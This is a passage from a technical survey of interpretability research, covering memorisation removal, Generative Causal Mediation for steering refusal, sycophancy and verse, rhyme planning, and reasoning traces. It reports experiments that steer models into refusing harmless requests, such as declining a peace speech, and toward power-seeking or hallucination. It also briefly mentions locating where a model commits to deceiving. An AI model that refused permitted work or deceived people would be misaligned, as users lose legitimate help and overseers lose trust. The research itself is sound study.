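where $P(s\mid p)$ is the probability of the continuation $s$ after its own prompt $p$, and $P(s)$ is its average probability after other prompts. A stock legal phrase gets a low ratio because it is likely after many prompts. A counting sequence gets a high one, since "24, 25, 26" is likely after "21, 22, 23" and almost nowhere else, yet it needs no memory of a particular document.

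A control model handles both cases because it shows directly what a model would write without having seen the text. The control model predicted a quarter of the memorised tokens, so those were never candidates for removal. The sample included shuffled passages, so the share for ordinary prose is probably higher. Whether memorisation can be separated from general language ability is only in question for the other tokens, and a fair test of an edit would count only those.

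### Whether the text stays gone

Pruning heads leaves the MLP weights unchanged, and longer prompts seem to bring some of the text back. In GPT-2 XL with the WikiText gates, the model still recited 5.6% of sequences when given 16-token prompts, 8.5% with 32 tokens and 23% with 50, even though it also had to match a longer continuation each time. The sequences differ between prompt lengths, so the comparison is rough. The increase fits the idea, also favoured by Lasy and colleagues, that disrupting whatever starts the recitation can leave the text stored in the model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro themselves describe pruning as mitigation, not unlearning.

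Editing the weights for one known passage at a time comes closer to removing it. The best method of Hakimi and colleagues left 24% of passages in OLMo-7B recoverable after five neuron edits per passage, and 2% after 20 edits.

Those figures come from restoring the original weights after every passage. When Hakimi and colleagues instead let the edits accumulate, with five per passage, average perplexity on WikiText rose by only 1.3 after 50 passages. After 100, it had risen from 16.6 to about 69, and accuracy on factual questions had dropped by 15 points. The damage also depended on the order of the edits, with the rise in perplexity ranging from 1.5 to 108. Only 3.7% of the 100 passages were still recoverable, so the method removed nearly all of them but damaged general language ability. REVS, an earlier editing method, raised perplexity by only 2.1 on the same 100 passages but left 26% of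 them recoverable.

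## Behaviours spread across a whole response

Long-form behaviours, such as verse, flattery and refusal, are properties of a whole response that no single token determines. A memorised passage has one correct next word at every position, so an experimenter can count how many a model gets right, but a model can write a poem or a flattering review in countless ways, which leaves no single correct text to score against. To find the components behind a long-form behaviour, researchers first need a measure that increases as the behaviour becomes more likely and that they can compute thousands of times.

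### Why marker words fail

The easiest way to measure a behaviour like refusal is to look for a telltale phrase. Refusals often include "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", and several earlier studies of refusal counted such phrases. These phrases suit patching because they usually come at the start of the response, so one or two forward passes are enough to see whether a refusal is starting.

A poem can start with almost any word, and a pattern of line breaks, rhythm and phrasing over many tokens makes it verse. Flattery has typical words, but they also appear in criticism. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues give an example in which a user says they love a haiku and asks for a critique. The unmodified model calls the poem "delightful". The steered model finds fault with each of the three lines but still describes one as "a lovely sentiment", which a search for "lovely" would count as flattery.

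Marker phrases are unreliable even for refusal, since a model can apologise and then answer, or decline without a stock phrase. Similarly, *Weight Patching* (2026) describes measurements on single tokens as often too narrow to show whether a model has taken in an instruction and is still following it.

A person or another language model can judge the whole response instead. But repeating this for every component takes a lot of labour or compute, and the judgement has no gradient with respect to the activations of the model being studied.

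### Generative Causal Mediation, step by step

In February 2026, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues proposed Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), which measures a behaviour using two of the model's own replies, one with the behaviour and one without.

1. Write two prompts that differ in one word, such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" (the original) and "Respond in verse. What is truth?" (the contrasting prompt).
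2. Let the model answer both, always taking the most probable token. A second model checks that one reply is in verse and the other isn't.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the output of one attention head with its output on the contrasting prompt.
4. With this patch in place, compute how probable each of the two stored replies is.
5. Do the same for every head and every pair of prompts, and rank the heads by their average score.
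6. Steer the model through the top few per cent of heads.

Let $p_o$ and $r_o$ be the original prompt and its reply, $p_c$ and $r_c$ the contrasting ones, and $z_o$ and $z_c$ the head's output on each prompt. The score, which the paper calls the indirect effect, is

$$\log \pi(r_c \mid p_o,\, z \leftarrow z_c) \;-\; \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o,\, z \leftarrow z_c)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a whole reply. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

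$$\log \pi(r \mid p)=\sum_t \log \pi(r_t \mid p, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

Under teacher forcing, the tokens of each reply are fixed, so a patch can't make the model generate a different reply. The score compares whole replies, much as the logit difference compares the names "Mary" and "John".

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' formula for the indirect effect doesn't subtract the unpatched model's score, although an indirect effect is normally a change and they describe theirs as an increase in the relative probability of the contrasting reply. This doesn't affect the ranking of heads, because subtracting the unpatched score would shift every head's score by the same amount. But the sign of a score doesn't reliably show whether patching the head raised that relative probability. A head that makes verse far more likely can still have a negative score if the prose reply remains more probable.

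### The gradient version

Direct patching needs separate runs for every head, so the paper also tests attribution patching. Write $f(z)$ for the log-probability of the contrasting reply minus that of the original reply, as a function of the head's output on the original prompt. A first-order expansion around $z_o$ gives

$$f(z_c)-f(z_o) \approx (z_c-z_o)\cdot\nabla f(z_o)$$

The left-hand side is the effect of the patch with the baseline subtracted.

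The paper prints the difference in the opposite order, as $z_o - z_c$, which reverses every sign and would rank the head that most promotes verse last. Taking the gradient on the contrasting prompt would not fix this, because the formula would then estimate the effect of putting prose activations into the verse run, which is also negative for a head that promotes verse. The gradient version did as well as direct patching in the experiments, so the error is presumably in the printed formula and not in the code.

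### How one early token can supply most of the score

Suppose the prompt asks for prose about time. The verse reply is "River flows without end", the prose reply is "Time is a measure", and each word is one token. The table gives invented probabilities for each token, without a patch and with each of two heads patched separately.

| Reply and patch | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Log-probability of reply |
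|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, no patch | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −10.13 |
| Prose, no patch | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −3.00 |
| Verse, head A patched | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −5.30 |
| Prose, head A patched | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −3.22 |
| Verse, head B patched | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −8.91 |
| Prose, head B patched | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −3.00 |

Without a patch, the score is −10.13 + 3.00, or −7.13. Patching head A raises it by 5.05, to −2.08. The first position accounts for 4.83 of this increase, because the probability of "River" rises from 0.1% to 10% and that of "Time" falls from 50% to 40%. Patching head B makes each of the last three words of the poem 1.5 times as likely, but raises the score by only 1.22. Because the score is logarithmic, a hundredfold rise in the probability of one very unlikely word outweighs moderate rises for several likely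 words.

The contrasting replies in the experiments were about 128 tokens long, so small effects at later positions could add up to more than they do here. But teacher forcing weakens those later effects, because once the text contains "River flows without", the model is likely to continue in verse whatever the prompt asked for, just as the first half of a recited passage can cue the second. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues don't break the score down by position, so it is hard to know how much of it reflects the whole reply.

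If the opening decides the rest of the response, a score that depends mainly on early tokens would be accurate. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering briefly at the start, often at a single token, keeps much of the control of steering at every token. The paper leaves open whether the effect lasts because a changed internal state persists or because the first words become part of the context and influence what follows. In the second case, the heads that GCM finds may only determine how the response begins.

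### From a ranking to steering

GCM determines where to steer and leaves open how. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried three methods. With $\bar z_o$ and $\bar z_c$ as the averages of a head's output over the original and contrasting prompts, and $\alpha$ as a strength between 1 and 10, two of them are

$$\text{mean steering:}\quad z \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar z_c$$

$$\text{difference-in-means:}\quad z \leftarrow z+\alpha(\bar z_c-\bar z_o)$$

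Mean steering replaces the head's output with a vector, while difference-in-means steering adds a vector to it. For both, the researchers computed a separate vector for each token position in the prompt and applied it at that position. The third method, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), trains a small edit for each head until the original prompt produces the contrasting reply.

They also compared five ways of choosing the heads. Three are variants of GCM: activation patching, attribution patching, and knockouts, which set a head's output to zero instead of replacing it with the contrasting output. The fourth, the main alternative to GCM, trains a probe on each head's output at the last token to distinguish the two kinds of reply, then ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-back examples. The fifth chooses heads at random.

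### Three behaviours in three models

The study used SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B, all trained to follow instructions, and 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks.

- **Refusal:** The goal was to make the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers wrote pairs such as instructions to plant a flower and instructions to plant a bomb.
- **Sycophancy:** The user presents a haiku, professes to love or hate it, and asks for a critique. The goal was to get the more critical reply when the user loves the poem.
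- **Verse:** GPT-4o supplied open questions such as "What is sorrow?", and the system prompt asked for either prose or verse.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged the steered replies on whether they showed the behaviour, stayed on topic and read fluently. A reply counted as a success only if it got the top mark on all three. One human annotator checked about 200 judgements of each kind and agreed with 82% to 95% of them (87% on average). Agreement was highest for verse.

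The judge was asked less direct questions for the other two tasks than for verse. For refusal, it rated whether the steered reply expressed more hesitation than the original. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that in several replies the model hesitates and then answers. Other replies are real refusals. In one, the steered model declines to write a speech promoting peace because the speech might glorify violence.

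For sycophancy, the judge rated whether the steered reply pointed out more flaws. But a harsh reply to someone who hates the haiku may be sycophantic too, because it agrees with the user. Steering could make the model treat the user as someone who hates the haiku without reducing its tendency to agree. A prompt with no opinion in it would help to distinguish this from a real drop in sycophancy, since an honest critique shouldn't depend on what the user thinks.

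### How well the chosen heads worked

The researchers steered between 1% and 10% of the heads, half of them, or all of them, at ten strengths each. This gave 120 settings for each combination of model, task, steering method and way of choosing heads, and 16,200 experiments in total. Averaged across models, tasks, steering methods and settings, the success rate was 0.40 for heads chosen by either activation patching or attribution patching, 0.34 for heads chosen by probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for heads chosen by knockouts.

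These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong to work. The next table gives the best result for difference-in-means steering using less than 10% of the heads, with the share of heads in brackets.

| Model | Refusal | Sycophancy | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B | 64% (8%) | 100% (1%) | 96% (8%) |
| OLMo-2 13B | 96% (9%) | 100% (6%) | 94% (9%) |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 94% (9%) | 100% (2%) | 96% (9%) |

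The results are impressive but optimistic, because the researchers picked the best GCM variant, share of heads and steering strength after seeing how each performed, and they used the same 50 prompts to rank the heads, build the steering vectors and run the test. Also, 8% or 9% of the heads is not a very small number. In a model with 40 layers of 40 heads, it would be about 130 or 140 heads, compared with the 26 that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect-object task.

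In a test on 3,240 matched pairs of settings, activation and attribution patching beat both probes and random heads, with p-values far below 0.001. But the pairs are not independent, because every setting for a task uses the same 50 prompts, and steering the top 5% of heads is much like steering the top 6%. The p-values therefore overstate the evidence for a lead of six percentage points over probes.

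Knockouts did no better than random. In the July 2025 workshop version of the work, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had reported that all three variants consistently outperformed the baselines. Knockouts may have failed because zeroing a head on a prose prompt tests whether that head suppresses verse, and a head that does so need not be a good place to add a signal for verse. Even so, knockouts supplied the best heads for two of the nine results in the table, refusal in OLMo-2 and verse in Qwen.

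Unlike GCM, probes can pick out heads that have no effect on the behaviour. For example, *COMPASS* (2026) found that steering the heads whose activations best predicted whether an answer was correct cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of maths competition problems from 40.8% to 23.6%. Steering heads chosen by their effect on the next token's logits consistently improved accuracy on short-answer problems.

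Yet probes sometimes beat GCM. In SOLAR with mean steering, heads chosen by probes had an average success rate of 0.61 on sycophancy and 0.33 on verse, against 0.46 and 0.13 for heads chosen by activation patching. With difference-in-means steering, activation patching did better on verse, at 0.46 against 0.15 for probes. Since the model and task were the same, which heads control verse seems to depend partly on the steering method.

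The choice of heads mattered least for ReFT. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared GCM with each baseline on every model and task, making 18 comparisons per steering method. At least one GCM variant did significantly better in 94% of comparisons for difference-in-means, 78% for mean steering and 44% for ReFT. Wang and Veitch similarly found for truthfulness that a well-optimised edit can make up for a poor location.

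The success rate fell when the researchers tried the best setup for each task on 300 samples from other datasets. Inducing refusal worked on 40% to 80% of ordinary harmless instructions, depending on the model, and inducing verse worked on 20% to 80% of creative-writing prompts from Reddit. Reducing sycophancy had worked on every haiku prompt, but it worked on only 10% to 30% of prompts in which a supposed expert gives an opinion about language technology. All 50 haiku prompts use one template with "love" or "hate" in the same place, so the vectors may have captured little more than a dislike of the poem.

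### How localised the behaviours are

Some of the paper's own results count against the idea that a few particular heads control these behaviours. On the haiku task, for example, steering a random 3% of the heads was enough for a 100% success rate, so the task is a weak test of methods for finding the right heads. Random heads may work because many heads carry the user's opinion, or because later layers pick up a strong enough signal wherever it enters the residual stream.

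Steering every head also worked about as well as steering the selected ones for some models and tasks, even at normal strength ($\alpha = 1$). Only attention heads move information between positions, so applying the average shift from prose to verse to all of them is close to rewriting the instruction in the prompt. The result shows that the intervention imitates a prompt for verse, but not how many of the heads the model needs.

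Selecting heads might still be worthwhile if it did less damage to other abilities, but the evidence is mixed. Steering all the heads sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. But on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the variants that selected the fewest heads tended to lower scores the most, while steering every head at normal strength lowered them very little. The best results with selected heads and difference-in-means needed strengths of 6 to 10, which probably push those heads' outputs far outside their usual range. The February paper is titled *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, and the title of the version for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling no longer includes the word "surgical".

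The strongest evidence for localisation comes from verse. In SOLAR with difference-in-means steering, heads chosen by patching had an average success rate of 0.46, compared with 0.13 for random heads, so the choice of heads matters there, at least for this way of steering. But GCM only tests whether a head can push the model towards verse, not whether the model relies on that head when someone simply asks for a poem. To test the latter, an experimenter could run the verse prompt, replace the top heads' outputs with those from the prose prompt, and see whether the poem turns into prose, using random sets of heads of the same size as a control.

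### Heads that only work together

GCM steers many heads at once but patches them one at a time, so it can miss heads that only matter together. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports such a case. Patching single heads did not noticeably move a model towards reasoning step by step, so the researchers patched the top heads of several functional types all in one pass.

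Another option is to search over sets of heads. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such a search with taking the top individual heads, on two datasets about gender bias. The joint search found sets with a larger effect than the top individual heads at every set size. It did about as well as a greedy procedure that adds one head at a time and retests. In GPT-2 small, its choices overlapped more with the greedy ones (0.64, where 1 means identical sets) than with the top individual heads (0.44). Nobody has yet shown that a joint search helps with verse or flattery, but these results suggest that the heads GCM picks may not be the best set of their size.

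### Other searches for the mediators of a response

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, reached a very different conclusion about where such behaviour arises. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones, for example replacing "bomb" with "book", and patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. In six small Qwen and Llama models, late MLP layers had the largest effects and most attention layers had almost none. GCM can't contradict this result because it tests only attention heads.

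Ganguli and Moraffah measured only the probabilities of the first token after the prompt, which only weakly indicate whether the model will go on to write something harmful. In their worked example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial, patching changed the most likely first token from "calor" to "shelter", neither of which looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial.

The paper's layer-by-layer results also don't fit its description of the experiment, which involved replacing every hidden state at a layer with its harmless counterpart. Doing exactly that would have made all later computation match the harmless run and given every layer the maximum score. Instead, the middle layers scored close to zero and the final layer scored below zero. Either the patch replaced less than the description implies or the positions in the two prompts didn't line up. A defence that steered the three highest-scoring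 layers improved refusals by only about 4%.

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, looked for the important dimensions of the residual stream instead of heads. They trained a steering vector $\delta$ together with a mask that switches off as many of its dimensions as possible. Training used pairs of replies, a preferred one $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$, and increased

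$$\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid h+\delta)}{\pi(r^+\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(r^-\mid h+\delta)}{\pi(r^-\mid h)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one layer. This has the same form as the GCM score, with the unpatched baseline subtracted. The difference is that Doan and colleagues optimised the intervention to raise it, while GCM takes the intervention from a second prompt.

When steering towards power-seeking, wealth-seeking or hallucination, the masked vector achieved 97% to 99% of the unmasked vector's score. In the power-seeking test, the mask kept 32% to 34% of the dimensions, whether the target was 10%, 20% or 30%, and for hallucination it kept 43% to 45%. Doan and colleagues describe the method as using 10% to 30% of the dimensions, which is the range of their targets.

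Doan and colleagues also report that 26.7% of the dimensions captured 94.3% of the steering effect. They measured this effect as the change in activations one layer later, not as a change in what the model writes. Anything added to a dimension of the residual stream at layer 15 is still there at layer 16 unless that layer cancels it, so the dimensions they edited were bound to change the most, whether or not they mattered to the behaviour.

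Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha came closest to a full circuit for a long response. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), they traced how the effect of a refusal steering vector spreads through three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their contrast pair is the same text run with and without the vector. They teacher-forced the steered reply in both runs and compared the most likely next tokens at each position. Where these differed, they used EAP-IG to score every edge after the steering layer by its effect on the logit difference between the two tokens. They averaged the scores over positions and replies.

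About 10% of the edges in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B recovered 85% of the vector's effect. For Gemma and Llama, the researchers also tested random circuits twice as large, which recovered less than 10% of the effect. This control is stronger than GCM's because it removes the vector's effect on the rest of the model when testing the selected parts. The circuits are much larger than those for one-token tasks, where 1% or 2% of the edges can be enough.

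Cheng and colleagues also found that the vector mainly changes what information the heads carry and has little effect on where they attend. Holding all attention patterns at their unsteered values reduced steering success by 9% on average, while holding the carried information fixed reduced it by 64%. This fits with GCM, which steers by editing the heads' outputs.

Their faithfulness score averages over single-token predictions on a fixed text and skips every position where the steered and unsteered runs agree. Once a refusal has started, the unsteered model will often continue it too, so the scored positions may be mostly early ones, as in GCM. The circuit also starts at the layer where the steering vector is added, so it shows how the effect of steering towards or away from refusal reaches the output, but omits the earlier layers where a model would normally recognise a harmful request.

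## Planning and reasoning over many tokens

Some words in a response depend on something the model computed many tokens earlier. For example, when it writes a rhyming couplet, it may select the last word of the second line before starting that line. A score for the whole response can't show this, because it sums over the tokens without recording which earlier position each one depended on.

### A test for planning

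In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write that word at least two tokens later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write words that lead up to it (backward planning). "The capital of Texas is Austin" could meet the first condition without the second. The model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" after "Texas" even without that representation.

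Predicting the future word from the activations is weaker evidence of planning than either condition. A probe could predict many later tokens when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model needs no plan to count this way.

English articles provide a simple test of planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" follows. Among the open Qwen-3 models, the 14B version wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B versions always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features (interpretable units that a second network extracts from the model's activations) that represent the planned word. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a", even in the 4B and 8B models.

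### Attribution graphs

Hanna and Ameisen found these features with attribution graphs, a method that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The method therefore replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, networks that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input $h$ by way of a long list of features $z$:

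$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat m=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is an activation function and $\hat m$ is the predicted output. Training keeps most features at zero on any given input, so that each active feature ideally represents one thing, such as a word or a rhyme sound. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes.

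In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. They built a graph for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each token.
2. Add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder's predictions leave out.
3. Hold the attention patterns at their values from the real run. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and these contributions are the edges of the graph.
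4. Trace the edges back from the output word and delete the minor ones.
5. Group similar features by hand, then change them in the original model to test whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

The attribution graph explains a single output and needs no contrasting prompt, unlike a circuit from EAP-IG. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are the successes. The error nodes have no interpretation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another.

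### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line.

The results of interventions at the newline met both conditions for planning. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words before it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". A second graph, for the word "like", suggests that the wording changed because the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons in the original line. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at different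 tokens, one at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the examples listed as a success ends in "hare", so the count may have included related words. The paper gives examples but no success rate for the words leading up to the rhyme. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

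### Disagreement over open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan. They used difference-in-means steering to switch each model from one rhyme sound to another. Adding the steering vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

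Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of a plan. The activations there encode the word's sound, so changing them is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that did not use the rhyme until the end of the second line would respond the same way. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models work roughly like this. Near the end of the second line, features that detect this position cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound forward.

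The two studies disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written under steering, deleted the first line and the final word, and let the model finish what was left. For example, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain", and "sun and" suggests "rain" even without a first line. Models produced the target rhyme about as often for steered lines as for ordinary lines, where the rate was above chance in all 23 models.

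Hanna and Ameisen instead kept the first line in place and continued to steer the model. They compared how often it reached the new rhyme from the wording it had written under steering and from its original wording. The rates were similar, so the new wording had not made the new rhyme easier to reach.

Both results could be right. A model can pass the first test by preparing only the last word or two, as with "sun and". In the second test, steering may make the rhyme signal so strong that it hides a small contribution from the wording. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short-range planning in their larger models, where a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". Neither study shows that small models shape a whole line around its last word.

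The newline is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the newline. The probes did well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one token with those from a first line ending in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the completion rhymed with the new word when they did this at every layer.

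| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline, although probes could also decode it in the other large models. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the effect moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62.

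Patching heads one at a time at the newline had no measurable effect, another case of heads that matter only together. Ma and Rui next ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the rhyme word. To isolate the route through these heads, they ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's activations replaced and stored the heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. When they did this for the top five heads, 57% of completions used the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole residual stream at the best layer.

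These rates come from just five pairs of prompts. They also measure only forward planning, because Ma and Rui counted final rhymes, and the prompts they show already contain the first words of the second line.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported replicating the Claude finding in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, injecting a feature for "around" worked at only one of 31 positions, where it raised the word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. But that position was the last token of the prompt, and the next word was the rhyme itself, so there were no words in between for a plan to influence. A July 2026 correction added that the same intervention at the newline has no effect in these models.

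### Circuits that distinguish token positions

At the newline, one of the five heads in Gemma-3-27B puts about 99% of its attention on the rhyme word. Most automatic circuit searches add up an edge's scores over all positions, so they could easily undervalue a head that matters at a single token. They add up the scores because prompts vary in length and structure. The seventh token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, so scores for that position aren't comparable across prompts.

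Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that result from adding up an edge's scores across tokens. If an edge scores +5 at one token and −5 at another, the total is zero and the edge looks useless. An edge that scores 0.1 at each of 100 tokens totals 10 and ranks above an edge that scores 8 at the one token where it matters. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, preventing the first error changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while drawing a different sample of the data changed only 3.9%.

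Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which ordinary EAP lacks. An attention head at token $t$ compares a query vector from that token with key vectors from token $t$ and earlier ones to decide where to attend, then carries over their value vectors. PEAP recomputes the head's output with just one of these vectors corrupted, and scores the edge as

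$$(z^*_{h,t}-z_{h,t})^\top\,\nabla_{z_{h,t}} M$$

where $z_{h,t}$ is the head's normal output, $z^*_{h,t}$ the recomputed one and $M$ the metric. Corrupting a key or query tests where the head attends, which attribution graphs take as given, while corrupting a value tests what it carries.

Haklay and colleagues combine prompts of different lengths by dividing each one into labelled spans, an arrangement they call a schema. In prompts about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both go in the subject span. A language model can write the schema and label the prompts. When it was given information about which tokens most affected the model under study, its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from schemas designed by people.

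In GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a date with a later year, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were just as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit has to include each edge at every position. Having fewer edges doesn't mean that the circuit uses orders of magnitude fewer heads and MLP layers.

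All of their tasks end in a single answer, and a schema requires the same spans in the same order in every example. Couplets could meet this requirement, with spans for the first line, its last word and the newline, but free replies to an open question generally could not. Cheng and colleagues, for example, find refusal-steering circuits by averaging edge scores over the positions of each reply, so they may miss edges that matter at only one position.

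### Decisive sentences in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and here researchers often work with sentences instead of tokens. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence affects the final answer by having the model continue from the same point many times. For a sentence $S$, the procedure is:

1. Keep the trace up to and including $S$, and let the model finish it 100 times.
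2. Cut the trace just before $S$, and let the model write a new sentence $T$ and finish it, again 100 times.
3. From the second set, keep only the runs in which $T$ differs clearly in meaning from $S$.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The sentence's counterfactual importance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T\not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the sentence in place and $A'$ the answer without it. Suppose 80% of continuations are correct with the sentence and 30% without it, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the sentence made no difference, it would be zero.

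Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved only some of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, had more influence than sentences containing calculations. An older method, which interrupts the trace and forces an immediate answer, ranked calculations highest. A calculation may reveal the answer even when an earlier decision had made that calculation almost inevitable.

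In one problem, a model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits of four bits each would give 20, and the model's reasoning trace starts with this answer. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three bits and the correct answer is 19. A sentence that makes the model recheck its answer could matter more than any of the arithmetic that follows.

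Bogdan and colleagues also identified "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But the attention a sentence received from them correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences in the resampling test (0.22 on average), so these heads can't replace resampling for finding decisive sentences.

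Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's effect, because the model may express the same idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measures the effect of keeping the idea out of the whole trace. Merrill and Srivastava use a related form of resampling to find where a model commits to deceiving.

Searching a model for a signal of good reasoning raises the same problem as searching for a planned rhyme. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic game in which it can abandon an approach and return to an earlier position. From early in the trace, probes predicted better than chance whether a solution would succeed, and by the end they predicted it very well. But steering the model along the directions they found did not consistently improve its solutions.

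### Heads that written reasoning bypasses

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, October 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning on the same task in Gemma-4-26B, a model that accepts images as well as text. The model sees two sample images that share a made-up label and a pattern, such as a small object, a large one and another small one. It then has to choose which of two further images gets the same label. One repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the old objects but breaks the pattern.

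Minegishi and colleagues patched attention heads at the position where the model gives its answer and ranked them by how strongly they favoured the image with the right pattern. They then set the top heads to zero. The table shows how often the model chose that image in 60 judgements per condition.

| Heads set to zero | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
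| The strongest head | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest heads | 50% | 100% |

With all three heads removed, the model's direct answers were at chance, but it was still right every time if it reasoned in writing first. In the traces the researchers inspected, models described the pattern and then checked it against the two candidates. Once the pattern is in the text, the model can attend to those words at later tokens and reach the answer without the three heads.

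The three heads may only pass on the choice of letter rather than recognise the pattern, because Minegishi and colleagues found them by comparing prompts in which the right image was A with prompts in which it was B. Each trial appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%. The table has no condition with three random heads removed, but the perfect score with written reasoning makes it unlikely that removing the heads damaged the model generally. Either way, the model needed the heads to answer directly but not when it wrote out its reasoning.

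The model may therefore not depend on a circuit found on short answers when it does the same task at length. An experimenter who disabled these three heads and tested only direct answers would wrongly conclude that the model could no longer do the task. The same mistake is possible with refusal or flattery if the test covers only the first token or a one-word answer. To rule it out, the experimenter would have to keep the heads disabled while the model writes freely and then judge the finished response.

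## The point at which a model commits to deceiving

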